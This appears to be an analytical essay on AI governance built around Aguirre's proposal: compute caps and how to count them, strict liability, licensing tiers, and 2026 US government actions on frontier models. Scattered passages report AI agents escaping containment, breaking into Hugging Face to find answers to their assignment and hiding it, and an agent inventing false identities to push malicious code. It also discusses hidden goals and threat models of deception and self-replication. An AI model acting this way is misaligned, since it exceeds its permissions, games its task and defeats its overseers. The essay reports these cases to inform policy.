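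The bound is useful only if both *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and *C* to be small because training never rewards the harm. These arguments give a plausible reason to believe in safety, but they are not measurements, so they don't yet provide the number that Aguirre also wants. The paper also lists what a method for separating claims from facts must do, but doesn't provide a finished one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

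*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the system would have the same alignment failures as agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden goal would have to appear either in the system's written explanations or in a pattern of serious errors. They concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

The safety argument for Scientist AI does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of it. LawZero is now working on such agents, so Scientist AI may not stay a passive tool for long. Scientist AI also fits awkwardly with the compute caps, which treat large amounts of computation as a sign of danger. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

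### The risks that tools would still bring

Aguirre is less confident that people can manage powerful tools than that AGI needs to be stopped. Asked whether they can, he answers "a clear...maybe".

A tool that serves its user well will also serve a malicious user. Someone who wants a chemical weapon today needs money and a team of chemists willing to break the law, and AI could replace the chemists. Aguirre thinks that better versions of current safety training may be enough to prevent such misuse if developers control access to their systems. In early 2025 he thought that models were in a "sweet spot", able to understand what people want but not to plan elaborate deceptions. The agent that invented false identities to push malicious code in July 2026 suggests that some leading models can now plan such deceptions.

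Human control of an AI system does not protect against a controller who wants to do harm. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic problem with superintelligence is how much power it gives its user or itself. Even a completely obedient system could help a dictator or a doomsday cult do great damage. Weaker tools would give such users less power, but a verified off switch would not help if the user did not want to turn the system off.

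Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to prevent, because anyone who has them can modify the model and remove its safeguards. Keep The Future Human calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release, similar to those on details of nuclear weapons and explosives. Such restrictions would leave more power with a few companies or governments. Aguirre doubts that open models would do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. He prefers public and nonprofit developers and wider ownership of AI companies. He also expects any AI capability to spread eventually, so restrictions would mainly give people time to prepare defenses. American restrictions alone might not give them much time, because the best open-weight models are now Chinese and only some months behind the leading models.

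Other risks come from machines that pass for people. Scams and fake sexual images harm individuals, and large numbers of artificial voices could damage public debate and elections. Aguirre wants laws against impersonation, liability for developers whose systems produce it, and technical records that trace a picture or recording to its source. He would also require watermarks on AI-generated material, though these mostly identify material made by people who follow the rules.

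Manipulation may be harder to limit because it is profitable. Aguirre expects companies to produce material that a particular person will find addictive, and to use AI assistants to steer what their users buy and believe. He would give assistants a legal duty of loyalty to the user, much like a lawyer's duty to a client. He admits society's failure to control the same business model in social media is a bad sign.

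Aguirre concludes that tools are probably manageable, given enough political will and coordination, as long as they remain about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025. Companies already sell much more capable systems. Anyone who relies on his conclusion now would have to either defend it for these stronger systems or argue for withdrawing some of them from the market.

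## How the compute caps would be counted and applied

Aguirre sets his limits on superintelligence in amounts of computation because regulators can measure computation more reliably than what an AI can do. Developers would report every model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and operate, or that runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The caps are 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A company that stayed at or below a tenth of each cap could avoid strict liability.

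### What the numbers amount to

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain part of the EU's AI Act, put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 989 trillion operations per second. About 100,000 of these chips would therefore reach the speed cap. They would draw roughly 100 megawatts, based on the conversion for data centers in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If they all ran one training run at full speed, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Real runs never use the chips fully. At the 50% use assumed in the Commission's examples, the run would take about 231 days.

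Both reporting thresholds are a hundred times lower than the caps, so 1,000 H100s could cross the training threshold in the same 116 days. Aguirre notes that about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, worth about $5 million in early 2025, would also reach 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He expects the rules to apply to smaller and smaller clusters, because the cost of a given level of computing performance has historically fallen by about 30% a year. If that continued, a cluster with the same performance as the $5 million one would cost less than $1 million after five years.

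Training GPT-4 took about twice the compute of the reporting threshold, and the cap is fifty times GPT-4's total. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) counted around 20 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. The cap therefore left room for growth when Aguirre proposed it. The EU also uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

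Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose questions a competent person can answer in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is the proposed speed cap. An earlier version of the essay used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s as its example cap. The arrival of reasoning models such as o3 may explain the increase.

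If only training compute were capped, developers could get around the cap by using more compute for inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is normally efficient can usually cut training compute about a hundredfold. Aguirre's plan also limits the speed of inference and counts inference toward the total compute behind each output.

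Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would set the caps much lower. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes prohibiting training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitoring it above 10²². They argue that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would already be over their limit.

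Scher and colleagues would also ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The two training caps differ a thousandfold largely because Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before any AI can automate AI research, while Aguirre leaves the prevention of AGI mostly to liability and licensing.

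### The four definitions

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define a model's compute to include the compute used to make any earlier models it was built from, or whose outputs it was trained on. These methods can produce a capable model with little additional compute. If regulators counted only the last stage, developers could stay under a cap by moving most of the work into earlier stages.

The first definition is the compute causal graph, which consists of all the past computations that could have changed a given AI output if their results had been different. These include the calculation that produced the output, the training of the model and the preparation of its data. If another AI wrote some of the data, the graph also includes that AI's training, and so on backward. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. A computation counts unless there is a clear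 reason to believe it had no effect.

The other three terms are defined as measurements on this graph. Training Compute is the total compute for a trained network, and Output Compute is the total compute behind one output, including that of every network that contributed to it. The Inference Compute Rate is the compute needed for the next output divided by the time between outputs. If a system uses 10¹⁹ FLOP on its next paragraph and takes ten seconds, its rate is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is the reporting threshold.

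Aguirre then applies the definitions to common cases. Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples) adds to the original model's compute total. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student's total includes all the compute that went into the teacher. If a company trains several models and people choose which one to keep, the compute used for the discarded ones does not count.

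The distillation rule matters most in practice. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's training. They call this the distillation loophole and argue that accounting rules will be of little use unless they close it. Their support for counting the compute used to train teacher models isn't fully independent of the plan, since Schreier works at FLI and they thank Aguirre for feedback on the paper.

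### A worked tally

Suppose a company wants a small, cheap chat model. It uses an older model of its own to write training examples, called synthetic data. It trains a large base model on this data and on human writing, fine-tunes it, and then distills it into the small model it sells. The table gives invented but reasonable amounts of compute for each step, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, and shows how much three sets of rules would count toward the small model.

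| Step | Essay | EU rules | Customary figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the older model | 10 | – | – |
| Write synthetic data with it | 15 | – | – |
| Train the base model | 60 | – | – |
| Fine-tune the base model | 6 | – | – |
| Produce the teacher's examples for the student | 4 | 4 | – |
| Train the student | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **103** | **12** | **8** |

The company would normally report 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that the usual method counts the computation for a model's main training run and later refinement, but not for teacher models or synthetic data. These omissions can be large. The synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much computation as its main training run, the same ratio as in the table, although phi-4 used an unusually large share of such data.

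The EU figure is slightly higher because the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher model. Casper and colleagues noted with approval that an earlier draft did.

Under the essay's rules, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about thirteen times the customary figure and just over the cap. The fine-tuned base model, at 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would be legal. Regulators would have to ban the student but allow its teacher, even though a distilled model is usually weaker than its teacher. The company could avoid this by making the teacher a little smaller. Still, the example shows that the total compute in a model's history can be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

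For the teacher, the three methods would give 91, 81 and 66, so their results differ much less for large models than for the small ones made from them. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a rougher correction that doesn't require tracing which models a model was built from. They estimate that reusing a model can cut the computation needed by up to a factor of ten, and suggest that regulators allow for this. Multiplying the computation used to train the student itself by ten gives 80, not far from the essay's 103.

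If the company had trained five students and kept one, the other four would add 32 to the total, or nothing if an employee made the choice. Casper and colleagues object to leaving out discarded branches because developers could use the exemption to hide a large part of their work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out the counting rules that a group of major AI companies prefers, would leave them out in all cases. Aguirre's position is between the two, but it depends on what counts as human judgment. An engineer who always keeps the version with the highest test score is doing what a short program could do, and if a program made the choice, the discarded versions would seem to belong to the causal graph.

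### An earlier way of cutting the chain

The idea of counting a model's ancestors predates this essay. In an earlier version, Aguirre referred readers to a proposal by David Dalrymple, who was lead author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple would also add up all the computation in a model's history, including the training of any AI that wrote some of its data, but he would end the chain at a date instead of at a human contribution. Developers would not have to count the computation behind any material they can prove existed before September 2021.

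A date is much easier to check than a "significant change". Dalrymple's date also avoids most AI-written text, since ChatGPT was released to the public more than a year later. But newer human work gets no automatic exemption, so a developer who trained on a novel from 2025 would have to show how much AI computation, if any, went into it. Under Aguirre's rule, a novel that a person wrote would add nothing, but someone would have to decide how much editing turns an AI's draft into a person's work.

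### What the definitions leave unclear

In Chapter 8 of the essay, Aguirre (2025) expects that regulators could count compute with "relatively little ambiguity" once they had good rules. His definitions are a serious attempt at such rules, but they leave several large questions open.

One question in measuring compute is what counts as an operation. Chips can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and the same chip may perform ten times as many operations per second on the short ones. Aguirre would use 16-bit numbers as the standard and convert other formats, but he leaves the conversion factors for later. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally. Dalrymple suggested weighting a 16-bit multiplication at 1.2 and a 4-bit one at 0.7, and described these weights as negotiable. A training run with 1.5 × 10²⁷ 4-bit multiplications would break the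 cap if all operations counted equally. It would stay within the cap under Dalrymple's weights, which make it equivalent to 8.75 × 10²⁶ 16-bit multiplications.

AI-written code is harder to count. A program that trains a model affects the model's output, so if an AI wrote the program, a strict reading would add that AI's Training Compute to the new model's total. If three generations of models each took 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and each generation wrote the training code for the next, the third would have a total of at least 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP and break the cap, even though each run was well below it.

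AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so this reading would affect nearly every new model. Its effect would depend on whether a human engineer's corrections are significant enough to stop earlier models' compute from counting toward new ones. If a quick review is enough, companies could formally comply without changing anything. If it isn't, each generation of models would have less compute left under the cap. Aguirre might welcome that, since it would slow down AI that builds better AI, but it would restrict developers much more than a limit on the size of training runs.

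Text from the internet raises the same difficulty. Much of it now comes from AI, often without a label, and Aguirre's definitions contain no exemption for public material. The European Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. Casper and colleagues would exempt free, openly available resources, partly because records of their origins are unreliable. They would consider still counting anything the developer had released recently, perhaps in the previous six months, so that a company could not publish a half-finished model and then treat it as exempt. Aguirre's rules probably need a similar exemption, because no developer could trace every web page to the model that produced it.

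It is also unclear whether the speed cap applies to each chat with a model or to the whole cluster that runs the model. A popular chatbot holds a huge number of chats at once. One person's chat normally has no effect on another's, so under the formal definition each chat has its own causal graph and its own modest rate. But Keep the Future Human gives a shortcut, which is to use the speed of the whole cluster. By that measure, a company that served its customers from a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s would break the cap because it had so many customers.

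The formal definition fits Aguirre's purpose better, because he wants to stop a system from thinking much faster than the people who oversee it. However, the definition would let a company run any number of copies of a model as long as the copies did not influence each other. Agents that exchange messages would share a causal graph, so it is important to decide when a group of agents counts as one system.

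The 10²⁷ cap has a similar problem. In the main list of provisions, Aguirre applies it to all the computation behind any output, but in two of the appendixes he applies it to Training Compute alone. A model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Training Compute, working on one long project at the maximum legal speed, would use up the remaining 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days. It would then have to stop under the first version of the rule but could continue indefinitely under the second.

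The choice also affects the composite systems that Aguirre favors. If a hospital linked three models, each with a separate history of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, their combined output would exceed the cap under the first version, although each model alone would be legal. The Frontier Model Forum would not add them together. Under the first version, a doctor who significantly changed what one model passed to the next would break the chain and lower the total. This stricter version would therefore reward companies for keeping people involved, which Aguirre wants from Tool AI, but it would rule out many large composites that operate autonomously.

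### From an American pause to an international agency

Aguirre wants a standards body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, to write the detailed rules. At first, developers would report good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would come with cryptographic proof of the FLOP and FLOP/s used to produce it. Developers would also estimate the energy used and money spent on each output. Casper and colleagues favor separate limits on cost for a similar reason: spending records can reveal a mistaken or dishonest compute figure.

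Estimates would have to be fairly precise near the cap. The European Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. At 10²⁷ FLOP, an error that large would be fifteen times the computation used to train GPT-4.

Keep the Future Human gives an example of how governments could introduce the caps in four steps.

1. The US executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The government urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift the pause if they refuse.
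2. Within about a year, companies operating in the United States must register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in a government database. Chipmakers must add controls to their products, so that a fast-linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working. A custodian of the hardware reports the total computation to the agency that runs the database.
3. The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members hold their own chipmakers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. They limit exports of advanced hardware to countries that stay out, and offer technical help to those that join.
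4. The chips begin reporting directly to the agency as well. The agency and the member countries agree on limits, which then become law in each country. The agency can later lower the caps, or raise them if developers can show that it is safe, perhaps with mathematical proof.

This order of steps is practical because a single government could start alone and have a working system to show other countries by the time negotiations began. The pause would also have had little effect on companies in March 2025, when no model had reached the cap. But the pause would begin as a request, before anyone had agreed on how to count compute. A company close to the limit could choose the customary method, which in the worked example would make a prohibited model appear to have used less than a tenth of the allowed compute.

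The register would help only with computers that the authorities know about. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals and listed no measure in Aguirre's proposal for finding hidden data centers. The plan therefore depends heavily on controls built into the chips.

Changing the caps could be difficult too. Dalrymple would have raised his limits slightly every day, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities at the end of a pause, and let an international board of experts vote to lower them quickly after a discovery that made AI more efficient. Aguirre's agency would have to agree on any change with the member countries, some of which might have companies that the change would hurt. A lower cap could also make existing models illegal, because the plan prohibits running a model above the cap as well as training one. Aguirre's example does not include an exemption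 or transition period for them.

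## Strict liability and tiered licensing

Aguirre aims two measures at AGI, liability and licensing. Liability would come first, because a legislature can change who pays for harm without waiting for detailed technical standards. Licensing would take longer. The EU's AI Act, for example, took about three and a half years to go from a proposal to a law in force.

### Who would pay

To win compensation, an injured person normally has to show that somebody was careless. American law drops this requirement for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people are careful. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by the law professor Gabriel Weil, explains that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. Aguirre wants legislation to put creating and operating AGI in this category. AI agents are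 now ordinary products, so without such a law a court might hesitate to call them uncommon, even though only a few companies train the leading models behind them.

Liability would also be joint and several. If a developer and the cloud company that hosts its model together cause $10 million of damage, the victim can collect the full amount from either one, and the two companies then settle their shares. This helps victims when one company is bankrupt or nobody can tell whose part of the system failed. The rule would cover companies that create, provide or host a system, but not its end users.

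Aguirre doubts that the threat of lawsuits would be enough, since lawsuits take years and probably end in fines that large AI companies can easily afford. He would therefore make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. An executive who took reasonable care would owe nothing personally, no matter how much damage the AGI did. Judges could also order a company to stop training or running a system that endangers the public.

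### The five safe harbors

A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing any one of five things:

- The system is small. Its compute is below a threshold set no higher than a tenth of the caps, or 10²⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for running it.
- The system is weak, meaning roughly that it performs below the level of human experts at its intended tasks.
- The system is narrow. It has a fixed and limited set of tasks that its developer designed and trained it for.
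- The system is passive. Even after modest modification, it could do very little without direct human control.
- The system is safe, secure and controllable, according to either a proof or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm.

A developer would need only credible compute estimates to qualify for the first safe harbor. For the others, the developer would write a safety case and get approval from a government agency or an auditor accredited by that agency. If a developer had not claimed a safe harbor in advance, a court would have to decide how to treat the system.

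The compute safe harbor has a gap because, read literally, it covers small systems even if they have all three AGI properties. If better algorithms made AGI possible with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, its developer would face only ordinary liability. Regulators could lower the threshold, but only after they noticed the problem.

### One overdose and three AI systems

Suppose a hospital patient receives ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner and suffers brain damage, and a court values the harm at $10 million.

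If the cause was a narrow program that only calculates doses of this drug and sets the pump, the developer has a safe harbor, so the family must prove fault, for example by showing that the developer never tested the program on patients with kidney disease. If the developer was careful, the family may get nothing under these rules, although existing law on medical devices would still apply.

A doctor might instead have asked a general, expert-level chatbot for the dose and followed its answer. The developer would claim the chatbot is passive. If that claim succeeded, the family would again have to prove someone was careless. But the claim would fail if ordinary scaffolding could easily turn the chatbot into a capable agent. The developer would then probably be strictly liable, even though the chatbot had only answered a question.

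The third possibility is a fully autonomous general system that runs the ward, reading the patient's records, ordering the drug and changing the pump setting. No safe harbor applies, so the family only has to show that the system caused the injury, and can collect the $10 million from the developer or the company hosting the system. The hospital is an end user, so it would be liable only under ordinary law. If executives had hidden tests in which the system made the same mistake, they could owe money personally and face prosecution. A judge could also order the system shut down before it harmed other patients.

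### The licensing tiers

Once licensing rules exist, developers could qualify for the safe harbor by following them. Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute use the same five risk tiers and agree on what developers must do before training, but they disagree on what developers must show before release.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release: Aguirre | Before release: Future of Life Institute |
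|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use | Safety audits by national authorities |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits | Approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
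| RT-3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Get a safety and security plan approved | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets required specifications | Certified formal verification that the system meets required specifications |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

At RT-3, Aguirre and FLI differ on what counts as evidence. Suppose an AGI has two independent off switches, and each has worked in 10,000 drills. A regulator could accept this as part of Aguirre's safety case if the developer also explained why a real emergency would resemble the drills. FLI demands proof, which no number of drills could provide.

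Neither standard would allow anyone to release an AGI soon. Aguirre's specifications include alignment with human values, which he argues nobody knows how to achieve. FLI's 2025 list omits this requirement, though its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) included it. The 2023 policy would also have allowed models above 10²⁷ FLOP if an international agency certified a proof of safety. Until such an agency existed, the UN Security Council would have had to approve them.

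The two 2025 documents also define autonomy slightly differently. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so, while the Future of Life Institute (FLI) considers only what the system can already do. A system that answers questions brilliantly and needs only simple scaffolding to become an agent would therefore be in RT-3 under Aguirre's essay but RT-2 under FLI's paper.

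Developers may not know a system's tier until they have trained it. A company could register what it expects to be an RT-2 system and end up with an AGI. Aguirre warns against building a system first and deciding later whether it is safe, because its owner will then be under pressure to use it. His tiers only partly prevent this. He would put some narrow systems, such as one expert in virology, in a higher tier than their properties suggest. He would also have regulators assume that users of a widely available model will remove any safeguard they can.

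### Making developers bear the risk

An AI company keeps its profits but leaves much of the risk to other people. Economists call this a negative externality, and the usual remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability does this better than a tax. A government can tax carbon dioxide because it can estimate the damage from each ton, but nobody can estimate the damage from a training run. Specific harms from AI, however, will often be traceable to a system and its developer.

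Strict liability also gives companies a reason to look for new safety measures. Suppose delaying a release for more tests would cost $3 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. The delay saves an expected $5 million in damage, so a company that pays for all accidents should delay. Under fault-based liability, the company might skip the tests if nobody else in the industry runs them, because a court might not consider skipping them careless.

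Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives, and they worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But a developer rarely captures all the benefits of its product, so making it pay for all the harm could also stop some worthwhile projects. Weil would use subsidies to correct this. Aguirre is closer to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung on the long-term role of liability, since he writes that it is ultimately "not the right mechanism" for preventing large-scale risks to the public.

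### When nobody can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A company worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from one that just bankrupts it. A large enough disaster might also leave no working courts. These limits are serious because, as Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes.

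Weil's solution is to charge companies for catastrophes that almost happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

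Those punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove in most AI cases. The amount also depends heavily on the jury's guess about the risk. An estimate of 0.02% would have produced an award of $200 million, and 2% would have produced $20 billion. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury at least gets to see how the system failed.

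The scheme also depends on warning shots, smaller accidents that reveal the larger danger. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused an accident that led to a successful lawsuit, developers would expect to pay for only a tenth of the risk they created. The July 2026 hacking test, for example, caused no known harm, so there would have been little to sue over. A comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his research, acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. It suggests basing punitive damages on how closely the two risks are linked.

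Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not release its system. With its own money at stake, the insurer would have a reason to demand evidence of safety, although no policy could cover every catastrophe. Weil's proposal still included this requirement when he presented it at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). Aguirre's liability rules rely on personal penalties, court orders and, later, licensing, and include neither compulsory insurance nor punitive damages for near misses.

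### Harms that are hard to trace or punish

Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove what caused the harm, which is sometimes straightforward. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* mentions that OpenAI models hacked the AI startup Hugging Face in 2026 without anyone intending it. Both the victim and the developer are known, so strict liability would make a claim like this much simpler.

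Other harms have no clear culprit. If thousands of AI-written posts mislead voters, no individual voter can show what they lost or which model wrote the posts. Weil gives another example, in which a company publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories learn from them, and a worried American rival rushes out a dangerous system. The first company contributed to the harm, but no court would make it pay. Joint and several liability does not solve this, because the victim must first show that each defendant is legally responsible.

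Developers of open-weight models also can't recall the weights or supervise their use after publishing them, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A court might still hold a developer liable if terrorists modified its model to build a weapon. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 policy would have made this liability explicit and covered leaked and stolen weights too. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American judgment is worth little if the developer has no assets within the court's reach. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible.

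### Which parts exist in law

The European Commission proposed rules on proving causation in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It imposes strict, joint and several liability, but the victim normally has to show that the product was defective. Aguirre's rules would require only that an AGI caused the harm.

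The AI LEAD Act, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. It would also require foreign developers to name a U.S. agent to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to sue them, but not necessarily to collect damages.

State laws already impose early forms of the licensing duties. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of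 such a company's annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

A published framework resembles a safety case, except that the developer largely decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the Commission, assess and reduce major risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them or require them to withdraw a model. These rules resemble registration in RT-2, but they don't require approval before release. None of these laws treats AGI as abnormally dangerous, requires permission to train it, or prohibits models above a compute cap.

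Congress may also override the state laws. A bipartisan House proposal from June would do so for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The closest thing to licensing in the United States came from the executive branch. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to the most capable models. As the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out, the order says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

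Ten days later, the government banned all foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried officials. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched the models off for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

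At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress reports that a broad release followed the administration's approval in July. But CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied that the government approves releases. The voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, 2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who could see it.

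The withdrawal shows that the US government can take a leading model off the market quickly without a new law. Unlike Aguirre's licensing plan, it came after release and restricted access instead of training. Officials also had no public standard for developers to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and suggests that the administration may have been punishing Anthropic for an earlier dispute over military uses of Claude. The Center for American Progress thinks the action may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could use the same power to favor friendly companies.

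Aguirre's plan would make the criteria public, but it would also give regulators far more power than they used in June, and its licensing provisions include no way to appeal a refusal. Requiring a license to publish weights might also conflict with the right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech but recommends building in the protections anyway.

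*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a Reuters story, that senators are drafting a bill under which the government could block the release of an unsafe model and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The September draft would also require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. Negotiators had not yet agreed on how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

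## The case for banning dangerous properties directly

Licensing lets a company build a dangerous AI if the company satisfies the regulator. Some people who share Aguirre's fears would rather outlaw certain abilities, no matter how little compute they require. Aguirre concedes part of their argument, writing that the amount of computation could become "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would have to regulate AI by its risks or capabilities.

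People are afraid of AI that copies itself to other computers, deceives its operators or designs its own successors, and a law can ban those behaviors directly instead of limiting compute. The law would still apply if a better algorithm delivered the same ability for a tenth of the compute, and it would not restrict a large but harmless model. It would also target failures that have already happened. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide what they were doing. A compute cap could have prevented the attack only by keeping the models too weak to carry it out.

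### Prohibitions, planning agents and red lines

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, is the best-known plan of this kind. It aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It would also prohibit AI that improves other AI at machine speed, AI that can break out of its environment, and "unbounded" AI, whose abilities its developers cannot predict.

Aguirre endorses the plan despite its greater political demands. In a footnote, he says he would also forbid systems that replicate and evolve, are designed to escape, or can improve themselves autonomously, as well as deliberately deceptive or malicious AI. The two camps therefore want to ban many of the same things, and differ mainly over whether to rely mostly on a compute cap or on the prohibitions.

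In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents are especially dangerous. An AI rewarded for a good answer within a minute gains little from acquiring power, but one rewarded for a company's profits over five years has time to benefit from it. Testing may not reveal the danger, because a test realistic enough to fool a capable agent might give it a real chance to do harm. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable agents of this type, and that governments should control the resources needed to make them.

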